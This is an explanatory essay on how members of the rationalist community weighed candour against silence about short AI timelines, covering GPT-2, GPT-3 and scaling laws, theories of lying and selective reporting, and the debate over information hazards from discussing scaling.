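# Honesty and silence about AI capabilities in the rationalist community

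## Scaling, AI timelines and the people who argued about them

Between about 2016 and 2021, some people who worried about the dangers of advanced AI came to think it might arrive soon. Many of them belonged to the rationalist community, a movement that grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s and is largest in the San Francisco Bay Area. Part of their reason was that neural networks, the programs behind modern AI, kept improving as their builders made them larger. If that continued, much more powerful AI might need little beyond money for computers. Some said publicly that they expected this, while others kept their predicted dates or their reasons private because they feared that sharing them would prompt someone to build such systems sooner.

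That silence was in tension with the community's commitment to candour. It raised the question of whether the community could keep quiet about a truth that might speed up what it feared, and what it would lose by doing so.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. A person's AI timeline is their probability distribution over when AGI, or another stated level of AI, will arrive. For instance, someone might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2050. People with "short timelines" put a lot of probability on the near future.

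### The community and its institutions

The community's main meeting place is LessWrong, an online forum that the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for readers of the Sequences, his essays on reasoning. Its welcome page lists two aims for members, to hold true beliefs and to be effective at reaching their goals. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives for starting the forum was to improve people's reasoning so that they could think better about AI, which few took seriously at the time.

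Seeking truth and succeeding at one's goals usually go together, since accurate beliefs lead to better decisions. But one commenter on the guide objected that nobody had ever settled whether they are the same thing. The two may diverge on AI timelines. A person can keep a true belief private without becoming less accurate, but members of a community learn from one another, so the others may never find out what one member withholds.

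Members also try to say how sure they are, preferably in numbers. The guide's example is giving an event a chance of 1% or lower where most people would call it extremely unlikely. Calibration measures how closely such probabilities match how often the events happen. LessWrong's entry *Calibration* illustrates this with two forecasters. The first is 60% confident in each prediction and right 60% of the time, and so is perfectly calibrated with a mediocre record. The second claims 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time, and so is more accurate but less well calibrated. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a timeline's calibration against that date alone. A forecaster has to make many smaller predictions along the way, and outsiders can check only the ones the forecaster has disclosed.

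Several organisations recur in the story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, researches how to keep very capable AI from causing catastrophe. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which spun off from MIRI in 2012, runs workshops on reasoning. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, studied threats to humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, funded much of the field's work.

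The other two organizations, DeepMind and OpenAI, build AI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. OpenAI started in San Francisco in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit arm in 2019. Some of the people who worried about AI worked at these organizations or advised people who did.

### What GPT-2, the scaling laws and GPT-3 showed

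The scaling hypothesis is the claim that making simple neural networks larger, with more data and computing power, is enough or nearly enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its opponents held that AGI would need new ideas about how minds work, and that making existing programs larger would soon stop improving them. For most of the 2010s the hypothesis was a minority view with little direct evidence behind it, until three publications from OpenAI changed that.

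OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It was a language model, a network trained simply to predict the next word of a text. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as a direct scale-up of the earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. Without any training for the test, GPT-2 scored 70.7% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The previous record was 63.7%, and people score above 92%. On familiar topics GPT-2 produced a reasonable passage about half the time, and its errors included describing fires burning under water.

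OpenAI did not release the full model at first, citing the danger of misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. Instead, it released larger versions in stages. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* said the full release was still a few months away, and it came that November. This caution differed from the kind rationalists were debating. OpenAI withheld a trained network because people might misuse it, but it told the public what bore on timelines, which was that a larger copy of an old design worked much better and that its builders expected more data and computing power to improve it further.

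In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on that expectation. They trained language models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured each one's loss, a standard gauge of prediction error. To compute it, take the probability *p* that the model gave to the word or word-fragment that actually came next, and average −ln *p* over a long text. A model that always gave the right answer a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. When the experimenters divided computing power well between model size and training, the loss *L* fell as computing power *C* rose, following a power law:

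L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the text is split into fragments. Multiplying *C* by ten multiplies *L* by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, so **each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the prediction error by about 11%**. Halving the error takes about a million times the computing power. A model with a loss of 3.0 would reach 2.67 with ten times the computing power, 2.38 with a hundred times and 2.12 with a thousand times. Over that thousandfold increase, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the right next fragment rises from 5% to 12%.

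Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that these are steeply diminishing returns. The result was important because it was so regular. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude in computing power. The shape of the network, deep or shallow, made little difference when its total size stayed the same, so clever design seemed to matter less than scale. They expected the trend to level off eventually, because text is never perfectly predictable. Their equations came into conflict at around a trillion parameters, though they thought this estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who worked on AI timelines, was among the people they thanked for discussion and comments on drafts.

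GPT-3 followed in May. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight models, the largest with 175 billion parameters, and found that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of computing power with only small deviations. They also found, as they could not have from the loss curve alone, that GPT-3 could often handle new cases of a task without further training if a user put a few worked examples at the start of the text. It could unscramble words and do three-digit arithmetic this way, and the larger models generally gained more from the examples than the smaller ones.

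The argument over model size can be seen in results on LAMBADA, a benchmark that tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Some researchers had noted that doubling a model's size had recently gained only 1.5 percentage points on it, and concluded that adding more hardware and data was the wrong approach. GPT-3, when given examples to work from, scored 86.4%, against a previous best of 68.0%. It was weaker on some other tasks. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of a smaller model with specialised training, and it performed poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

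### Gwern Branwen's essay

Many readers in 2020 took those results as a modest advance at great expense, according to Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who had followed LessWrong and the debate over AI risk for years. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), Branwen recalled that he had regarded GPT-3 as the crucial test of scaling and thought scaling had passed, then found people on Twitter complaining that GPT-3 did not even beat the best existing systems. He wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) because they irritated him.

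In the essay, Branwen also argued that better text prediction might lead to general ability. Early in training, a model improves a lot by learning trivial things such as which letters are common. Later gains are tiny and hard to get. Branwen's example is a sentence in which Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. Always picking the right pronoun, rather than guessing, improves a model's score by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any human reader would notice the difference. If the last small reductions in error depend on understanding cause and effect, or what other people are thinking, then an 11% cut may matter far more than its size suggests.

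He admitted that this reasoning had never convinced him before the results came in, since a model might in practice need more text than exists, or get stuck on surface patterns. In a mock dialogue, he asked himself what abilities the next large drop in loss would bring, and answered that he did not know and knew of nobody who did.

### From a curve to a date

People who think AGI requires more computing power can estimate when it will arrive, while those who think it requires an undiscovered idea have no good way to do so. Suppose AGI would take a thousand times the computing power that trained GPT-3, which is about ten doublings. If the computing power used in the largest training runs doubles every two years, roughly the historical pace of improvement in chips, reaching that level would take twenty years. If developers increase their spending so that it doubles every six months, it would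 take five. Beliefs about scaling therefore shape timelines, which also depend heavily on how much developers choose to spend.

People had made such calculations long before GPT-3. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec projected that affordable computers would rival the human brain in the 2020s. Legg updated similar projections on his blog before and after he co-founded DeepMind. Branwen remembers him projecting a first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030.

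The weak point in timelines based on scaling is the step from loss to ability. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvement in the loss could hide abrupt changes in what a model can do, and abilities are still hard to predict from loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes some tasks on which models improve steadily with scale, others on which they level off, and some on which they get worse. Nobody in 2020 knew why the curves had the slopes they did, either. A theory that predicts the slope for modern language models from the statistics of ordinary text, when data is the bottleneck, came only in 2026, with *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues). Short timelines based on scaling were thus a bet that an unexplained trend would continue and that the abilities would come with it. The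 bet could be reasonable, but two careful people could infer different dates from the same graph.

### Why the belief might help a developer

Laboratories are more willing to risk a large training run when they are confident in scaling. Branwen put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million, which is a lot for an academic laboratory but very little for a government or a large company. He thought Google had the hardware, staff and money to do the same, and lacked only the belief that it would work. He also thought DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece from many separate inventions, whereas OpenAI had staked its future on scale. He quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had named "conviction" as the missing ingredient once data and computing power were available.

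Branwen also quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who held that the one secret worth keeping about the atomic bomb had been that it was possible, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is about halfway to finding it. By that reasoning, a sincere and well-argued statement that scaling leads to AGI could make powerful AI arrive sooner, even if it contained no technical detail.

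The early evidence on this is mixed. On 26 October 2020, five months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, Branwen noted that no other model had come near GPT-3 in size. Published results had evidently not been enough to convince OpenAI's rivals, at least not quickly. By May 2022, when he wrote *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own equivalents, and DeepMind and Google Brain had made scaling a priority. Branwen was right that the scaling curves would hold, but he also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. They did so after the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, pushed them into it, and he later marked the prediction as his most important wrong one.

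All of these systems are now far behind the state of the art. As of December 2026, the strongest public models work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, and it writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research.

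## Lying, withholding and selective reporting

Someone who expected AGI soon, and feared that saying so would hasten it, could lie about their timeline, keep quiet about it, mention only the evidence for a longer one, or refuse on principle to discuss the subject. Rationalists disagreed about which of these an honest person may do, and some of the disagreement was about what the words mean.

### Four ways to keep a belief from others

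*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of **lying** as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the person believe it. The definition depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. A forecaster who sincerely predicted AGI by 2020 was wrong but did not lie. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 but tells a reporter that it is a century away is lying, even if AGI does take a century.

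**Withholding** means not saying what one believes, without asserting anything false. On the traditional definition of lying, it is not a lie because the speaker makes no statement, unless the silence has an agreed meaning. In the California case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror committed perjury by not raising his hand in response to questions, because his silence counted as a no.

**Selective reporting** means saying only true things, chosen so that they favour one conclusion. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Her reply leads John to think that she hasn't seen Valentino, whereas if she had declined to answer, he would have known that he didn't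 have an answer.

**Glomarization** means refusing to answer a question as a fixed policy, whether or not there is anything to hide, so that the refusal reveals nothing. The name comes from the *Glomar Explorer*, because the CIA would neither confirm nor deny having records about the ship. Suppose colleagues think there is a 30% chance that a researcher has a short timeline. If the researcher refuses to discuss timelines only when theirs is short, a refusal reveals that it is short. If the researcher would refuse either way, a refusal should leave the colleagues' estimate at 30%. If the researcher would always refuse with a short timeline but only half the time with a long one, a refusal should raise the estimate to about 46%.

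### Yudkowsky's rule

For years Yudkowsky followed what he calls the wizard's code, after a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin in which wizards may keep the truth to themselves but never say anything false. In *Meta-Honesty* (2018) he says that following the code makes a speaker easier to believe and trains them to notice half-truths. But he would lie to the Gestapo about Jews hiding in his attic, so he could not truthfully claim to follow the code without exception. He also thought it favoured people quick enough with words to avoid a false "Fine" when asked "How are you?"

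Yudkowsky's replacement has two parts. People should not lie where a highly honest person wouldn't, and they should answer with complete honesty when asked when they would lie. Each exception must be one the speaker would defend in public, even to someone who had never heard of the rule. Yudkowsky insists that the rule does not allow people to lie freely as long as they admit it when asked. Pace (2019), in *[Review] Meta-Honesty*, gives the reason for the second part: people cannot demand more honesty from others than they can manage themselves, but they can find out when each of them would lie.

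The rule restricts false statements, so it permits silence. Yudkowsky writes that if he had been on a secret date, he would say he couldn't tell you where he was last night. You would know he was hiding something, but you wouldn't believe anything false. He concedes that other people may not see this as more honest than lying. He cites seven experiments with 3,883 participants in which people deciding what to tell someone often judged it more ethical to leave information out than to tell a kind lie, while people on the receiving end often judged the reverse. Those lies were meant to help the listener, so the result bears only loosely on AI timelines, but it suggests that a speaker can think it ethical to stay silent even when the listener resents it.

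Yudkowsky thinks Glomarization, which means refusing to answer whether or not there is anything to hide, works only for narrow subjects. A navy can always refuse to say which submarines carry nuclear weapons, but he can't always refuse to say what he did last night, even though he might sometimes have been hiding a fugitive. AI timelines are a narrow subject, so a researcher could consistently refuse to discuss them, and by his reasoning someone who can refuse has no need to lie. But the refusal has to start before there is anything to hide. A researcher who talked freely about timelines until 2020 and then stopped would give attentive colleagues a strong hint.

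A person who follows the rule has to describe their own policy only when someone asks. The essay's opening summary covers when one would "lie or mislead", which is broad enough to include selective reporting, but its fuller statement mentions only lying. On the broad reading, a colleague could ask, "Would you mislead people about your timeline if you thought the truth would speed up AI?" and expect a true answer or an open refusal. The colleague may not use such questions to get at the timeline itself. If someone declines to give a timeline and is then asked, "Would you hide a five-year timeline?", they may reply that the question comes too close to the facts and answer a more general version. They must never lie about when they would lie. A listener who doesn't think to ask about the policy may never learn that a silence was deliberate.

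### Davis's coin flips

Zack M. Davis, another LessWrong writer, thought the focus on outright lies missed the more common danger. In *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, Davis (2019) imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and a listener who thinks both biases are equally likely. Someone flips the coin ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads.

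If the reporter had planned all along to report those three flips, the listener should think it 89% likely that the coin favours heads. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability is about 6%. Since the reporter makes the same three true statements in both cases, the listener has to know how the reporter chose them to be sure of reaching the right answer, and a wrong guess can lead to a probability that is far off. Given enough flips, a trusted reporter can make people believe nearly anything. Even a coin that lands heads 99% of the time yields about 100 tails in 10,000 flips, and a reporter could mention only those to give the impression that it favours tails.

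Davis worried most about whole communities in which well-meaning people filter in the same direction. The essay pictures a society split between Blues and Greens, where a third of all facts happen to help the Blue side, a third the Green side and a third neither. In a Green city, anyone who reports more than one Blue fact for every three Green ones starts to lose friends and promotions. Suppose nine facts bear on some decision, three of each kind. Davis scores the public discussion by its entropy, which here measures how evenly people's attention is spread over the nine facts:

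- Full and equal coverage scores log₂ 9, or about 3.17.
- Green partisans who suppress every Blue fact score log₂ 6, or about 2.58.
- Truth-seekers who stay within the limit score about 3.03, because each can afford to mention one Blue fact and different people mention different ones.

Davis warns that the assumptions are made up for convenience. The small loss in the last case depends on people leaving out different facts, but people who feared speeding up AI had reason to leave out the same ones, those suggesting that scaling would work. If all the truth-seekers left out the same three facts, they would score 2.58, the same as the partisans.

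Davis grants that nobody can report everything. A LessWrong commenter later gave the example of someone who takes iron supplements once a week and never mentions it. Acquaintances will wrongly assume that the person doesn't take them, yet nobody would call the silence deceit. The commenter drew on the philosopher Paul Grice, who studied what people in a conversation expect of one another, such as relevance. This is a good answer to anyone who demands full disclosure, but it doesn't resolve the coin example. A reporter who always gives the fourth, sixth and ninth of ten flips misleads no one. Listeners are misled when the reporter chooses flips by how they landed and they assume otherwise. Davis's partial remedy is to tell people how one is filtering, where that is possible without provoking the punishment one fears. Someone might say, "I don't discuss evidence that could help a laboratory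 build AGI." Listeners would then know that the evidence they hear from that person leans one way.

Davis (2019), in *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, argues against Yudkowsky. Someone who checks whether a sentence is literally true may be asking whether it is true as the audience will understand it, or whether it is true on some possible reading. Almost anything can pass the second test. In Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, a state science institute tries to discredit a new alloy by announcing that a crack may appear after long use and that nobody can entirely rule out some unknown reaction. Davis imagines the statement's writer, who knows that the alloy has passed every test, checking each sentence and finding it true.

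Davis suspects that people under pressure to deceive who forbid themselves only lies will become expert at deceiving without lying. The essay supports this psychological conjecture with a scene about a scientist from a novel. Davis admits that a ban on lying restrains an enemy, who can then only pick out damaging truths, and that the essay has no better theory of honesty to offer.

Meta-honesty may be stricter than Davis suggests. A highly honest person would not have written the statement about the alloy, so the first part of Yudkowsky's rule arguably forbids it. But each speaker has to judge what such a person would do, and nearly all the examples in *Meta-Honesty* are about outright lies, so someone who wanted to mislead could probably interpret the rule as permitting it.

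### Five cases

Neither writer applied these ideas to AI timelines in the essays above, so the verdicts in the table extend what they wrote. "Literal truth" refers to the wizard's code. "Davis's test" is whether listeners have a fair idea of how the speaker chose what to say.

| Case | Literal truth | Meta-honesty | Davis's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stating a short timeline but not the reasons | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it if the speaker admits to holding reasons back |
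| (b) Saying nothing | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it unless listeners take silence for a long timeline |
| (c) Saying "nobody can know" while privately planning for ten years | Allows it on one reading of the words | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| (d) Publishing only reasons for long timelines | Allows it | Unclear, but the speaker may have to admit it if asked | Forbids it unless the speaker discloses the filter |
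| (e) Giving the public a milder view than one holds | Depends on the wording | Unclear, but forbids a false answer to a direct question | Forbids it unless the speaker says that the view is toned down |

In case (a), a researcher might say there is an even chance of AGI by 2030 and decline to explain. Listeners can't check the reasoning and have to rely on the researcher's record, but they know the reasoning is missing. It is worse if the researcher, when pressed, gives respectable reasons instead of the real ones. Each of those reasons may be true, but listeners would be weighing evidence that did not produce the forecast.

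How honest it is to stay silent depends on what people expect to hear. An unknown programmer who never mentions AGI misleads nobody, but a well-known forecaster's silence may mislead readers who assume that such a person would speak up on coming to expect AGI soon. If the host of a meeting asks whether anyone expects AGI within ten years, and those who do keep their hands down, they come close to doing what the Californian juror did. The University of Maryland Department of Philosophy, in *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), describes a paper in which Nathan Robert Howard and Nick Laskowski define acting honestly as following the rules that others have trusted one to follow. On that account, a rationalist who keeps quiet about timelines may be acting dishonestly, because the community asks its members to share their probabilities, but an engineer bound by a confidentiality agreement is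 not.

"Nobody can know" is true if it means that nobody can be certain of the date. Most listeners would take it to mean that no useful estimate is possible, and a person who has made an estimate and arranged their life around it does not believe that. By the traditional definition, the statement is a lie if it means what listeners take it to mean, and a misleading truth if it means only that certainty is impossible. Yudkowsky's meta-honesty rules it out more simply, because its exceptions are for people who cannot safely decline to answer, and this person could have said "I'd rather not give a date". However, planning for AGI within ten years does not prove that someone expects it by then. A person who puts the chance at 15% might sensibly prepare for it, as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. That person could still say "probably not within ten years, but I'm preparing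 in case", which is more informative than "nobody can know" and just as safe.

Case (d) works the same way as the statement about the alloy. A writer in 2020 who privately believed in scaling could have accurately reported only GPT-3's weaker test results and the steeply diminishing returns to computing power. The writer would have left out GPT-3's jump on LAMBADA and the regularity of the scaling curves, which were the main reasons to expect more. Limited space would not excuse this, because the writer would have chosen the facts for the conclusion they supported. Such selection would be fair in a debate, where everyone knows that each speaker argues for one side.

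### A milder view in public

Case (e) caused an open quarrel in October 2023, over AI policy more than timelines. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who worked at the London AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety community of deceiving the public. They had met many people who privately believed that a saner world would already have stopped work on AGI, and that continuing carried more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. In public, the same people promoted "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer keeps building larger models but commits to take precautions, or to pause, if the models show specified dangerous abilities.

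Their central claim was that **hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe false things is lying**, whatever your intentions. They also argued that it was bad strategy. People had often told them that theirs was a minority view. They blamed this on the silence of those who agreed with them, and said that each person who stayed quiet made it harder for the next to speak. They argued that people should be honest even when honesty seems to increase the chance of doom, because lies have more side effects than the liar foresees and people copy the leaders and funders around them. Most of their evidence came from private conversations, which readers could not check.

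A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, objected to the word "lie". The commenter said that hiding a belief may be misleading but that most people would at most call it a lie by omission, and thought the loaded word was being used in place of an argument. The traditional definition of lying supports the objection, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some writers count withholding information with intent to deceive as lying. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up by one of the two authors, defines lying as conveying "anti-information", which is anything that predictably makes people more wrong, even by accident. But if a person can lie by accident, calling them a liar no longer shows that they did anything cowardly. The follow-up also accepts some lies, such as those told to a murderer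 at the door or to protect one's private life.

The same commenter pointed out that supporting a second-best policy is not dishonest. A person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it might pass, so long as they don't pretend that $15 is what they want. Some of the people being criticized may also have sincerely held the milder view. A commenter on LessWrong thought that many of them expected policies short of a pause to bring the risk below 10%.

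Leahy and Alfour singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop responsible scaling policies, for the "loudest silence". Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views, and linked to a post he had just written. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he wrote that an immediate pause would be the safest course in an ideal world, that the world was not united enough to enforce one, and that very good scaling policies might cut the risk tenfold. His critics were right about part of what he believed, but he said it publicly and explained why he backed a different approach. Two days later, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy also set out a position on a pause in *We're Not Ready* (2023), after several people had told him it would help if he were explicit. He wrote that AI able to transform the world could come soon and that people were not prepared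 for it. That colleagues had to ask suggests that his view was not common knowledge, even among people working on the same policies.

The hardest examples involved government. One commenter, who had interviewed people in AI policy, described advisers who warned officials that AI could help terrorists make biological weapons, although they worried more about AI taking over. The commenter did not call this lying, because the advisers believed the weapons danger was real and nobody had asked about their other concerns. Giving a falsely reassuring answer to a direct question would be a lie. Another commenter cited a Senate hearing at which Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said that he didn't know and that the question was very difficult, then turned to measures that would help in either case.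 The commenter thought this misrepresented Matheny's beliefs. That is a guess about what he believed, and "I don't know" can be a sincere answer about AGI. Another participant in the thread thought it was a stretch to call Matheny's answer a lie.

Policy workers had a practical reason for restraint. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (2023) is a dialogue between OliviaJ and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. OliviaJ had once felt much as Leahy and Alfour did, but became more sympathetic to the advisers after moving to Washington. OliviaJ had heard second-hand of someone whose congressional office took them less seriously after they raised the risk of extinction. One second-hand story is weak support for a silence with such serious consequences, and OliviaJ gave it little weight. Habryka sympathised with people who found the subject too hard to explain in a short meeting, but much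 less with those who asked friends to conceal their beliefs or connections. He thought it would be very hard to regain the public's trust if people found out about the concealment.

OliviaJ also judged the common practices one by one. OliviaJ thought it wrong to say that there is "some chance" of catastrophe when one thinks it overwhelmingly likely, but probably acceptable to leave extinction out of a meeting with people who had no background in the subject. OliviaJ disliked requests that everyone avoid the press for fear of discrediting the cause, but leaned towards approving of requests for quiet for fear that governments would speed up AI. OliviaJ therefore took the purpose of a silence into account, whereas Leahy and Alfour judged it by what it led other people to believe.

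## The argument for keeping quiet about scaling

The case for staying quiet to avoid speeding up AI starts from the fact that true information can do harm. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A **data hazard** comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea without the details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. A capable developer can work out the rest, and Bostrom, like Wiener, thinks it helps merely to know that a bomb is possible. An **attention hazard** comes from drawing attention to something already public. Anyone who wants to do harm has many options to search through,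 and discussing the most dangerous ones shortens the search. Bostrom's three other forms, which matter less here, are bad examples that people imitate, signals about the sender, and vivid wording that provokes reactions a dry account would not.

Before GPT-3, the scaling hypothesis looked like an idea hazard. It takes one sentence to suggest making a network a hundred times larger, and a laboratory with enough money can work out how. Once OpenAI had published its results, an essay about them was mainly an attention hazard. Bostrom thinks an attention hazard can still be serious, because further discussion makes a public idea more prominent. But he also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because people infer that a hidden idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir he calls rather dull, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

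Bostrom catalogued the harms of information without trying to weigh them against its benefits. A summary of later writing by Nonlinear, an organisation that helps to start projects meant to benefit the long-term future, offers two tests. One is potency, or how large an effect the information could have. The other is counterfactual rarity, or how few other people know it or will soon find it out anyway. The summary recommends considering restrictions on the information when both are high. When the information is potent but common, it makes more sense to restrict what people do with it, as laws against building nuclear weapons do. Rationalists who argued about scaling mostly agreed that a route to AGI would be potent information, but disagreed about how rare it was.

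### Dates, directions, evidence and methods

A person with a short timeline has four different things to disclose:

- **A date**, such as an even chance of AGI by 2030.
- **A direction**, meaning a claim about which approach will get there, such as "scaling works".
- **New evidence**, meaning a result or argument that others have not seen. The scaling curves that Kaplan and colleagues measured were new evidence in January 2020.
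- **A method**, meaning a way to do something that others cannot yet do.

Vaniver, a LessWrong administrator and MIRI employee writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2019 that publicly explaining the reasons for a short timeline can make a short timeline more likely. If someone's reason is that "technology X and technology Y" might fit together neatly, a reader may go and combine them. Vaniver compared this to scientists' private hunches about whether nuclear weapons were possible, which it was sensible to keep secret.

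Vaniver admitted that someone who tells nobody about an idea for combining X and Y will not hear if others have already tried it and failed. Vaniver thought that private discussion would reveal many such facts and that public discussion was not obviously much better.

This is a reason to hide X and Y, but not the date. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion, in October 2021, made this distinction. Posting there that timelines are short seemed harmless to them, but explaining why could do harm if the explanation pointed to an obscure line of research, or gave new evidence or good new arguments for a well-known line that few people accepted.

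However, sharing one category of information can reveal another. A commenter in the 2019 discussion cited the Space Shuttle. The United States said that the shuttle would save money, which was plainly untrue. The Soviets assumed that the Americans were being rational, inferred that the shuttle must have a secret use, and built a copy to be ready when that use came to light. There was no such use, but if there had been, the Soviets might have found it by asking what the Americans knew. Similarly, if a researcher known for work on language models suddenly announced a five-year timeline, colleagues could guess which research direction had prompted it.

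### Five premises

Someone who thinks a particular statement about AGI would do more harm than good has to accept all of the following:

1. The statement reaches people who can act on it.
2. They do not already believe it.
3. Their acting on it brings AGI sooner.
4. Sooner is worse.
5. The loss is greater than whatever safety research gains from the statement.

The fullest public argument over these premises took place on LessWrong in October 2021, shortly after a researcher who had worked at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. The researcher recalled being discouraged from writing a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, on the grounds that a real conversation about it among rationalists would bring AI sooner. A reader asked whether anyone actually believed this and wanted to defend it. One commenter "kind of" did, but thought the effect was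 not huge.

### Who was listening

The half-convinced commenter pointed out that the community lived very close to some of the world's best AI laboratories. Over the years, the commenter had also changed their mind about how many important people in AI read LessWrong and related writing. The premise requires only that some readers could influence a laboratory's budget, even if the forum had few readers overall.

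A date gives even such readers little to act on. The participant who separated dates from reasons made an exception for a famous AI researcher or politician who announced in a prominent article that a focused project could build AGI now. Such an announcement might help start an international sprint to build it, whereas a LessWrong post would not.

Some later testimony also suggests that publishing forecast dates does little to encourage scaling. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who had helped publish a forecast of short timelines saw no jump in the chipmaker Nvidia's share price when it came out. Venture capitalists who heard that AI companies' revenue would soar seemed to want to invest in small firms that build products on other companies' language models, since few could afford a stake in the largest laboratories. In this commenter's experience, persuading people to take short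 timelines seriously was nearly the same as persuading them to care about AI risk. This is one person's impression, and by then the largest laboratories had already committed to scaling.

A claim that scaling works is easier to act on than a prediction of when a capability will arrive. An executive can decide to spend more on larger models without understanding how they work, and new evidence for scaling helps justify the spending. Fewer people can act on the details of a method, because trying it takes skills and equipment, but those who can try it learn exactly what to do.

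### Whether they already believed it

In the 2021 exchange, the sceptic granted that someone writing in 2017 might have had reason to hold back, but said that the horse had since left the barn. The sceptic argued that if the head of an AI company was not betting on scaling after GPT-2, GPT-3 and everything that OpenAI and Branwen had written, one more LessWrong post would hardly change that. The half-convinced commenter answered that the vast majority of AI companies still did not take the scaling hypothesis seriously, so more discussion could still draw researchers and effort into it. Someone else remarked that even if one horse had left, there could be others.

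Many people had heard of scaling but few believed in it, so each side was partly right. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* says the consensus was that the GPT-3 paper was disappointing. According to a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI researchers at Meta, Facebook's parent company, weren't convinced that scaling up existing methods was a plausible path beyond human intelligence until ChatGPT came out two and a half years later.

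Many developers still doubted scaling, but a laboratory that had dismissed OpenAI's own measurements was unlikely to be persuaded by a forum post that repeated them. This weakens the argument for keeping quiet about scaling as a research direction. It does not weaken the argument for keeping quiet about new evidence, which developers have not yet had the chance to dismiss.

In 2020, LessWrong's moderators had to decide whether to promote a post about a possible "AI overhang", meaning that developers could already afford to build far more powerful AI than they had tried to build. One moderator worried that promoting the post might encourage companies to scale up drastically without concern for safety. After talking to others, the moderator promoted it anyway, explaining that many machine-learning researchers already held the view and that the post had already spread on other sites. The moderator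 added that the post discussed safety more than the next such post probably would, that promotion mostly sent it to people who worried about safety, and that a good write-up might help those people to coordinate.

In the comments under that post, Branwen set out why Google's laboratories had not copied OpenAI. One reader doubted that the comment should get much attention, because it amounted to a persuasive essay urging other groups to compete with OpenAI. Another replied that technology executives hardly needed prompting to wonder why a competitor had something they lacked. The first reader answered that any carmaker could have concluded for fifteen years that electric cars were the future, yet most had been slow to switch. If executives can have an idea for years without acting on it, a persuasive essay might make a difference, but so might many stronger pressures, such as a competitor's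 sales.

### Whether talk brought AGI closer

The half-convinced commenter in 2021 said that discussion of short timelines had some effect on the research into scaling laws, and that this research had some effect on OpenAI's decision to scale its models aggressively, which sped up progress by "a decent amount".

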